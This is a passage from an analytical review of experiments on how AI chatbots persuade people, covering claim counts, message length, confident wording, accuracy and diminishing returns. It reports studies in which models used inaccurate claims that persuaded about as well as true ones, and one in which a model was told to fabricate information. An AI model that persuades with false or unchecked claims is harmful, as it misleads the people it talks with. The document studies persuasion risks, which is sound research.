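| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues had predicted that the ratings connected with information would fall most, and they did. This makes it less likely that the restricted AI lost its advantage mainly by seeming cold or annoying. But a shorter message would probably score lower for argument and learning even if it lost only explanations and rebuttals. The ratings are evidence that the messages' content mattered, but that content includes more than checkable claims.

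Researchers can also reduce claims more directly by forbidding a model to use facts. Messages can then keep the same length and speed, but the model has to replace the facts with something. If it uses vague assertions, the experiment measures the effects of both worse writing and fewer claims.

### Length and speed as explanations

An AI that makes more claims usually writes more, so the apparent effect of claims could be an effect of length. The main evidence against this is the 2026 analysis of both together, in which persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. The number of messages is an even weaker explanation, because deep canvassing led to long conversations but was less persuasive on average than the basic prompt.

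One comparison in the 2026 data, however, favours length over the number of claims as the explanation. The coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3.0 to 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12. At 0.30 pp per claim, it should have been about 2.2 pp more persuasive than the coached debaters, but it was no more persuasive, and the 95% range for the difference extends only 1.7 pp in either direction. Total word counts were much closer, at roughly 350 for the restricted AI and 280 for the debaters (all own calculations, based on average message length and number of turns).

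This comparison shows that two persuaders can be equally effective when one makes more than twice as many claims as the other. It doesn't prove that words matter more than claims, because humans and AI models differ in many ways, and the debaters may have made up for having fewer claims by choosing them better.

The coaching is a weak test of whether the claims themselves persuade. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp, with a 95% range from −0.5 to 2.5. If each of their 1.6 extra claims added 0.30 pp, the rise would be about 0.5 pp (own calculation). The result is consistent with that, but also with claims having no effect. The debaters also wrote 19% more words per message after coaching.

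Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that speed may work in another way, by giving people who receive long, rapid messages less chance to examine claims and think of counterarguments. Making many claims would then help an AI persuade partly because people don't have time to reject the weak ones. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so the researchers checked for faster fading when they contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later.

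The follow-up didn't find that the AI's effect faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%. This counts slightly against the idea that the AI persuaded people mainly by overwhelming them, but both shares are imprecise, and the comparison is between AI and people, not between fast and slow versions of the same AI.

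### Confident wording

A model that cites many statistics may also sound very confident, and people may respond to the confidence. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found some evidence for this in a quiz experiment. Participants answered ten two-choice questions while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them. The persuader had to argue for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

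Participants chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. To find out why, the researchers counted words and measured how positive the language was. They also counted three kinds of expression:

- "maximizers", such as "completely" and "totally";
- "boosters", such as "deeply";
- hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably".

In an analysis of all five measures together, only maximizers had a statistically significant mediating effect. Claude used them more often than people did, and persuaders who used them more succeeded more often.

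The estimate for maximizers was 1.4 percentage points, or about 18% of Claude's advantage in that analysis. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points or about 61% (own calculations of the shares), but too imprecise to rule out zero. So the result doesn't show that confident wording mattered more than length. Liu and colleagues also warn that maximizers may stand in for some other feature of the model's writing that they didn't measure. They didn't count factual claims, for instance. The researchers also didn't assign maximizers, just as the UK experiments didn't assign claims, so the analysis needs the same kind of assumption.

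Other results make confident wording look less important. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude, but it was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment. In the 2026 experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than people. Adjusting for all three didn't reduce the AI models' advantage.

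The studies may disagree because they used different tasks. In a two-choice quiz, a short "that's definitely wrong" may be enough to make someone switch answers. An opinion about housing or immigration policy gives a persuader more to argue about. Counting maximizers is also a crude way to measure confidence, since a precise statistic in a plain sentence can sound confident without them. Still, these words don't explain why AI did better in the political conversations.

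### What people feel they learned

People can only be informed by claims that they notice and understand. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned led Hackenburg and colleagues to the same general conclusions as the claim counts did. But the two measures differ for individual models, as these changes from the other seven prompts to the information prompt in experiment 3 show (own calculations from the published averages):

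| Model | Added claims | Added felt learning (points) | Added persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 18.4 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 22.2 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

The models rank in the same order on persuasion and on how much people felt they learned. Their order on claims is different, since Grok-3 added the most claims but came third on the other two measures.

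The ratings may also help explain why Grok-3 gained so little from its extra claims under the other seven prompts. Participants rated their learning only 0.4 points higher with Grok-3 than with the older GPT-4o (own calculation). People may need to learn something from a claim before it can change their minds, and they apparently learned nothing from most of Grok-3's extra claims, which may have been irrelevant, repetitive or already familiar.

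Four models are too few to establish this, and the order would be the same if the ratings simply followed persuasion. Still, the ratings offer a plausible reason why a claim adds more persuasion under some prompts than others.

The 2025 experiments found that giving models personal details about participants, so that they could tailor their arguments, increased persuasion by only 0.43 pp on average (95% range 0.22 to 0.64). This small effect doesn't rule out relevance as part of the explanation, because a model can often pick relevant claims from the conversation alone. If someone says they worry about energy bills, the model can respond with a fact about energy bills without being given their age or party.

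### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

Participants in the UK experiments showed little sign of being able to tell true claims from false ones, though one might expect true claims to work better if claims persuade people by informing them. In 2026, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

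Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the number of all claims or of accurate claims alone better predicted persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The total number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The researchers conclude that the quantity of claims seems to drive persuasion whether or not the claims are accurate. With only 13 groups, one or two unusual models could produce much of the gap between 89% and 75%, but the researchers also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

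The 2025 results point partly the other way. For experiment 3, Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis of total and inaccurate claims implies that each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 pp more persuasion, and each inaccurate one with only 0.01 pp more (own calculation). The difference is statistically significant. As in the first round, though, differences between models could explain it. Grok-3 combined many false claims with a fairly small persuasive effect, and if it was less persuasive for other reasons, its false claims would wrongly appear to be the cause.

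Random assignment could settle the matter, and the researchers tried it in experiment 2. They gave Llama-3.1-405B the information prompt with or without an added instruction to use fabricated information. The instruction changed the persuasive effect by −0.73 percentage points (95% range −1.74 to 0.28), so it didn't help and may have hurt slightly.

But the model hardly followed the instruction. The share of claims rated inaccurate rose by only 2.5 percentage points, from about 25% to 27%. The information prompt produced about nine claims per conversation in that experiment, so the instruction replaced a true claim with a false one in about one of every four conversations (own calculations). Even if false claims did not persuade at all, this would reduce the persuasive effect by less than 0.1 pp, at 0.30 pp per claim. The experiment shows that this instruction did not make the model more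 persuasive, but it provides almost no evidence on whether false claims persuade as well as true ones.

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues is a better test of whether truth makes arguments more persuasive, at least for questions with a known answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Those with Claude got 82.4% right when it argued for the correct answers and 55.1% right when it argued for the wrong ones. Claude was persuasive in both cases, but more so when it argued for the correct answers. It removed about 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made, and turned about 22% of the correct answers into errors (own calculations).

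Part of the reason may be that some participants could recognize a bad argument. People chose the answer Claude argued for 72.6% of the time before it first tried to mislead them and left them at least 80% confident in the correct answer, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Human persuaders showed no such decline. People seem to discount an AI after noticing that it is arguing for something they know is false, though the researchers didn't assign these experiences at random, so some other change during the quiz may have contributed.

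Most people are far less likely to catch a false statistic about planning law or hospital waiting times during a nine-minute conversation. This could explain why accuracy matters more in the quiz than in the political experiments. If so, a claim can persuade people by seeming informative, even if it is false, and its effect could shrink among people who know the subject or have time to check.

### Holding the number of claims fixed

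These results suggest that claims are probably one of several causes of persuasion. The association between claims and persuasion holds without the information prompt, and claims predict persuasion better than word counts do. But a claim's effect seems to depend on its content, so no single value per claim will hold for every model and prompt. The results may also not extend beyond changing opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take real political action.

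None of these experiments shows whether larger or persuasion-trained models would still be more persuasive if they made no more claims than the models they were compared with. The restriction on length and speed changed how AI models could use their abilities, but the researchers didn't use it to compare small models with large ones or trained models with untrained ones.

Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could adapt the method that kept average message length on target, adjusting each model's target number of claims daily until a small model and a large one made the same number. They could control a reward model more strictly by letting it choose only among candidate replies with equal numbers of claims. If it still added most of its 2.32 pp to the Llama models' persuasive effect, the added claims couldn't be the main reason for that gain.

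Matching the number of claims across models of different sizes would be harder, because a small model that has to make more claims may produce false or clumsy ones. It would be better to limit the large model to the number that the small one makes without help. That would show how much of the large model's advantage remains without its additional claims, although the limit might also force it to leave out explanations that depend on them.

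## Do extra claims add less once a conversation is already full of them?

Extra claims probably add less as they pile up, although no experiment has yet measured how quickly their effect shrinks. The clearest sign comes from experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first reported under the title *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. An AI writing at full length and speed made about 25 more claims per conversation than one limited to human length and speed. At 0.30 percentage points (pp) per claim, the average slope from 2025, those claims would have added 7.5 pp, but the actual difference was 4.2 pp.

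Every share calculated so far uses the same value for each claim, 0.30 pp. If early claims add more than that and later ones add less, 0.30 pp is too low for the single claim a reward model adds to a short list and too high for the twentieth claim from a newer GPT-4o.

### A line or a logarithm

With a constant return, each claim adds the same amount however many came before it:

effect = starting level + 0.30 × claims

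With a logarithmic return, each *doubling* of claims adds the same amount:

effect = starting level + gain per doubling × log₂(claims)

Log₂ counts how many times 1 must double to reach a number, so log₂ of 8 is 3. Going from 20 claims to 40 adds four times as much as going from 5 to 10 on the straight line, but the same amount on the logarithmic curve.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line to the relationship between claims and persuasion. They tested a line against a curve for model scale, but they describe no such test for claims in their methods. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the persuasive effects of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders against the logarithm of the number of claims they made, which assumes that each extra claim adds less. The fit explained 89% of the variation both overall and among the human groups, and 90% among the AI groups. The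 main text doesn't compare this fit with a straight line, so the result doesn't establish that extra claims add less. The researchers have released measures computed from the transcripts, but not the transcripts, so others may be able to make the comparison.

A logarithmic curve, in which each extra claim adds less, can fit the data closely even when a straight line fits about as well. For the eight prompts in experiment 3 of the 2025 study, a straight line explains 72% of the variation in persuasive effect and a logarithmic curve explains 73% (own calculations from the published averages). Those prompts ranged from about 2 claims to about 22, but there are too few of them, over too narrow a range, to tell the two shapes apart.

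### What the curve would look like

The comparison between unrestricted and restricted AI covers higher counts, from about 12 claims to about 37. That is 1.6 doublings, so a logarithmic curve through the two points rises by 2.6 pp per doubling. The value of one more claim is then about 3.7 pp divided by the number already made (all own calculations):

| Claims already made | Value of one more claim (pp) |
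|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.31 |
| 37 | 0.10 |

The curve's slope matches the 2025 slope of 0.30 pp per claim at about 12 claims. On the curve, an extra claim adds more than 0.30 pp below that point and less above it.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the difference was 4.2 pp rather than the predicted 7.5 pp. The 95% range for the difference runs from 2.8 to 5.5 pp, and even the lowest plausible slope from 2025, 0.23 pp per claim, predicts 5.8 pp. But the two figures come from different models, and the researchers may have counted claims somewhat differently in the two studies. If one method counted more claims in the same text, each claim would seem to add less.

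If the shorter messages or slower replies also reduced persuasion, the lost claims account for less than 4.2 pp. The curve would then be flatter than 2.6 pp per doubling and even further from the straight line.

Two other comparisons do suggest a flatter curve. Across the eight prompts in experiment 3, persuasion was 1.4 pp higher for each doubling in the number of claims. Comparing unrestricted AI with the coached debaters gives the same figure. The debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation, while the AI made eight times as many, or three doublings, and was 4.1 pp more persuasive (own calculations). The agreement may be partly luck, since people and AI models differ in many ways besides their claims.

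### Where the curve fails

The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them in persuasion. The straight line predicts a 2.2 pp lead for the AI, the steeper curve 3.6 pp, and the flatter curve 1.9 pp. All three predictions are above the 95% range for the measured lead, which ends at 1.6 pp, though the flatter curve's is only just above it (own calculations).

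The debaters may simply have chosen better claims, so it is safer to compare each model with itself. The next table shows what happened in experiment 3 when a model received the information prompt instead of one of the other seven, along with what the line and the steeper curve predict (own calculations):

| Model | Claims, other prompts → information prompt | Line predicts (pp) | Curve predicts (pp) | Actual gain (pp) |
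|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

The straight line fits worst for the two models that made more than 25 claims, and the logarithmic curve fits both much better. But the curve is far off for the older GPT-4o, which started with the fewest claims and increased them by the largest factor. On the curve, it should have gained more persuasiveness than any other model, but it gained the least.

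The evidence that extra claims add less when there are already many is therefore stronger than the evidence that the first few claims are especially valuable. Each claim does seem to add somewhat more when there are few, but the slopes in the rounds with fewer claims, about 0.40 pp per claim, are only about half the 0.75 pp that the steeper curve gives at five claims.

A logarithm also works poorly near zero. It is undefined for a conversation without claims, and 52 of 1,500 conversations in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had none. Just above zero, it greatly magnifies small differences in the number of claims. In the second round of experiment 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.9 claims under deep canvassing and 8.0 under the information prompt. The steeper curve predicts a gap of 8 pp between the two prompts, while the straight line fitted to that round predicts 3 pp (own calculations).

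A curve that is nearly straight for the first dozen claims and then bends might fit better, but there are too few published averages to establish where it bends.

### A randomized test on conspiracy beliefs

The closest thing to a direct test is on a different subject, conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) recruited Americans who believed one and had a GPT-4 model argue against it. Participants rated their confidence in a statement of their own belief, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,290 participants to eight versions of the procedure.

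In one version, they told the model to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive". In another, "No Facts", they told it to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning.

| Version | Claims per conversation | Specific factual claims | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.2 | about 12 | 10.9 |
| Concise | 17.7 | about 8 | 13.8 |
| No Facts | about 7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

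(The approximate counts are own calculations from the published percentages.)

Cutting about a third of the claims, from 26 to 18, did not detectably reduce persuasion. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the concise version was 2.7 points more persuasive than the standard one, with a 95% range from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The No Facts version, which made 7 claims, was 7.2 points less persuasive than the standard one, a difference well beyond what chance would explain. Adding claims thus seems to have mattered a great deal between 7 and 18 but hardly at all between 18 and 26.

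The No Facts model made different kinds of claims as well as fewer of them. It turned to stories and emotional appeals, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, such as how hot the steel in a building became. The drop in persuasion may therefore come from losing specific facts, even though the pattern looks like flattening.

The concise result is more useful, but imprecise. Costello and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. If the number of claims explained the whole gap between the No Facts and standard versions, the concise version should have lost 3.2 points if the effect of claims is linear, or 2.2 if it is logarithmic (own calculations). Both losses lie just outside the 95% range, so the concise version did better than expected in either case.

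A likely reason is that the model cut selectively. It cut much more of its rapport-building than of its facts and evidence, which fell only slightly in the researchers' ratings. A model that has to be brief may drop its weakest material first, so cutting claims at random might reduce persuasion more.

A second experiment, with GPT-5.2, compared a full dialogue with a single tailored message. The message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (95% range 58% to 101%). The 2025 political experiments found something similar. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the model moved it 3.6 points more. Most of the effect seems to come from the first stretch of argument. But neither comparison isolates the number of claims, because a conversation also lets the model answer objections.

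### How the shape changes the share explained

The choice between a straight line and a curve matters most for the reward model, which added 1.15 claims to the Llama models' conversations and made them 2.32 pp more persuasive. The starting number of claims affects the result only on a curve. Using the steeper curve, the added claims explain 41% of the gain if the models started from four claims, the best available estimate, but 52% from three and 33% from five (own calculations).

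The next table applies both curves to the gains for which there are enough figures. Every share in it is an own calculation.

| Gain | Claims | Line, 0.30 pp per claim | Curve, 1.4 pp per doubling | Curve, 2.6 pp per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama (2.32 pp) | 4 → 5.15 | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Reward model, commercial models in experiment 3 (0.80 pp) | 9 → 9.3 | 12% | 9% | 16% |
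| Newer GPT-4o over older (3.50 pp) | 3.9 → 11.7 | 67% | 64% | 117% |

The flatter curve is more credible. Under the steeper one, claims would account for more than the newer GPT-4o's whole lead, and the gain expected of the older GPT-4o under the information prompt would more than double. At 0.40 pp per claim, which is typical of rounds with few claims, claims account for 20% of the reward model's gain, close to the 22% from the flatter curve. Allowing for diminishing returns therefore raises the share that claims explain for the Llama models, but probably only from about a seventh to about a fifth.

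The measured gain from fine-tuning can't show which shape is right, because it is equally compatible with the line and the steeper curve. The few claims that fine-tuning added would raise persuasion by 0.13 percentage points on the line and, if the models started from four claims, by 0.37 points on the steeper curve (own calculation).

Whether extra claims could explain the whole gain from model scale depends on the shape of the relationship between claims and persuasion. If it is a straight line, Llama-3.1-405B would need about 25 more claims than Qwen1.5-0.5B to explain its lead, and the first-round totals rule that out. On the steeper curve, it would need only about seven times as many claims, such as seven to the smaller model's one, which the totals easily allow. The ceiling of about two fifths on the share of the gain that claims explain therefore depends on assuming a straight line.

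But the flatter curve requires a fortyfold increase in claims (own calculation). If Llama-3.1-405B made about four claims per conversation, as the Llama models did in experiment 2, Qwen1.5-0.5B would need to have made only one in every ten conversations. On the steeper curve, it would have made about one in every two. Qwen1.5-0.5B probably made more claims than that, even if most were false, because it wrote nearly eight messages per conversation. A model that makes almost no checkable claims is also likely to be failing in other ways, and a logarithmic curve would wrongly include the effect of those failures in the effect of missing claims.

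### Why later claims might add less

A persuader who knows the subject will usually present the best evidence first. The information prompt instructs the model to do this, so its thirtieth claim is likely to be weaker than its third. The later claim may also be more likely to be false, but participants seldom noticed false claims. If later claims add less, the more likely reason is that they are less relevant or less forceful.

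Later claims may also repeat earlier ones. Word-for-word repetition seems rare, since 30,314 of the 30,662 claims that Costello and colleagues extracted in their first experiment had distinct wording. But two different statistics about hospital waiting times can make the same point, and a count based only on wording would treat them as two claims.

Limited attention could also make extra claims add less. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments made nearly six claims per message (own calculation), and people who skim a 294-word reply will miss some of them. If attention is the limit, returns would diminish even if all the claims were equally good, whereas if later claims add less because they are weaker, a better-informed model could keep persuading for longer before its returns fell.

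Existing knowledge may have a similar effect, because people don't learn anything new from a claim they have already heard. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 pp among those at the 75th.

The opinion scale stops at 100, so people near the top have little room to move up. Participants in experiment 3 ended at about 72 on average, so this ceiling should affect many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI led the humans by 8.7 pp among people whose starting agreement was at the 25th percentile, but by only 3.7 pp at the 75th. A ceiling would produce this difference, but another possible reason is that people who already agree may know the arguments.

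Researchers could separate these explanations by plotting claims against persuasion only for people who began below, say, 40 on the scale. If the curve straightened, the scale probably caused the flattening. If it stayed bent, the cause would more likely be the claims or people's attention.

### The information prompt doesn't help every model

If added claims have diminishing returns, asking for more facts should help less when a model already offers plenty. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the request can even make a model less persuasive. In their first experiment, in August 2025, four models argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition or against a $15 federal minimum wage. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used the same information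 prompt as the 2025 UK experiments.

The effects below are increases in the percentage of people taking the model's side, so they aren't comparable with effects on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Model | Plain prompt (pp) | Information prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

The three increases are small enough to be due to chance. The drop for GPT-4.1 is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance (own calculations). A second experiment, in November 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Chen and colleagues conclude from both experiments that the information prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT substantially less so.

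The small gains fit a flattening curve if these newer models already made many claims without being asked. The loss for GPT-4.1 doesn't fit, because a logarithmic curve rises ever more slowly but never falls. Either too many claims can make a model less persuasive, or the prompt changed something else, such as the model's tone. The first explanation seems unlikely, because the typical chatbot in the first experiment wrote 614 words over the whole conversation, about a third as many as the unrestricted AI wrote in the 2026 UK experiments (own calculation).

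The results for the first experiment don't include the number of claims under each prompt, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4.1 followed the instruction. The same prompt had helped GPT-4.5 and both versions of GPT-4o in the UK. The experiment covered only two issues, and each model argued one side of each, so the reversal might also depend on the subject. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a curve fitted to one company's models will describe another's.

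### Facts did less to get petitions signed

For some outcomes, extra information may add little from the start. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ask UK adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. Across two experiments with 17,950 responses, the researchers measured whether people signed and whether they supported the petition.

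In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mixture of other prompts. But it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the mixture. The second experiment tested eight strategies. The information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the approaches raised it by 23.7.

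People's ratings of how much they had learned followed the same pattern. Across conditions, the ratings correlated with changes in support at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. Their correlations with signing were slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilizing supporters are different tasks. Effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who didn't already support the petition, and effects on signing among people who did. Someone who already favours nuclear disarmament may need a prompt to sign more than another statistic. The researchers checked whether a ceiling on the attitude scale explained the split and found that it didn't.

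Information still had a large effect (16.2 pp), and the right kind may work better. In the 2026 comparison with professional fundraisers, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. It raised donations by 17.2 pp of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.4 pp for the fundraisers. Facts about what an action accomplishes may persuade people to act when facts about the issue don't. However, the petition experiments don't report claim counts, so nobody can yet plot how the effect on actions changes with the number of claims.

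### Fixing the number of claims at several levels

Costello and colleagues call for experiments that vary the amount of evidence more finely. Researchers could randomly assign one model to make 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48 claims per conversation. Because each level doubles the one before, the results would help distinguish a constant effect per claim from a logarithmic curve. If every claim added 0.30 pp, going from 3 to 6 claims would add 0.9 pp and going from 24 to 48 would add 7.2 pp. On a logarithmic curve, both steps would add the same amount.

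Such an experiment could distinguish the line from the logarithm with 1,000 people at each level. Final opinions in the 2025 experiments varied by about 16 points after adjusting for starting opinions, so the standard error for the difference between those two steps would be about 1 pp. The predicted difference is 6.3 pp under the line and zero under the logarithm (own calculations for both the standard error and the predictions). Detecting a gentler bend, or comparing several models, would take more people.

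Message length and reply time should stay the same at every level. Forty-eight claims over seven messages is about seven per message, which would take roughly 200 words at the restricted AI's claim density (own calculation). At lower levels, the model could fill the same space by explaining each claim more fully. But 200-word messages that average less than half a claim each may bore people, so some participants should receive shorter messages with the same number of claims.

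The researchers would also need to control which claims the model uses. They could prepare a pool of claims on each issue, have other people rate how convincing each one is, and then have the model either start with the most convincing claims or choose at random. If later claims added less only when the model started with the most convincing ones, the cause would be that the later claims were weaker. If the gains shrank just as fast with random claims, the cause would be how the audience responds to additional claims, and giving the model better facts would do little to change that.
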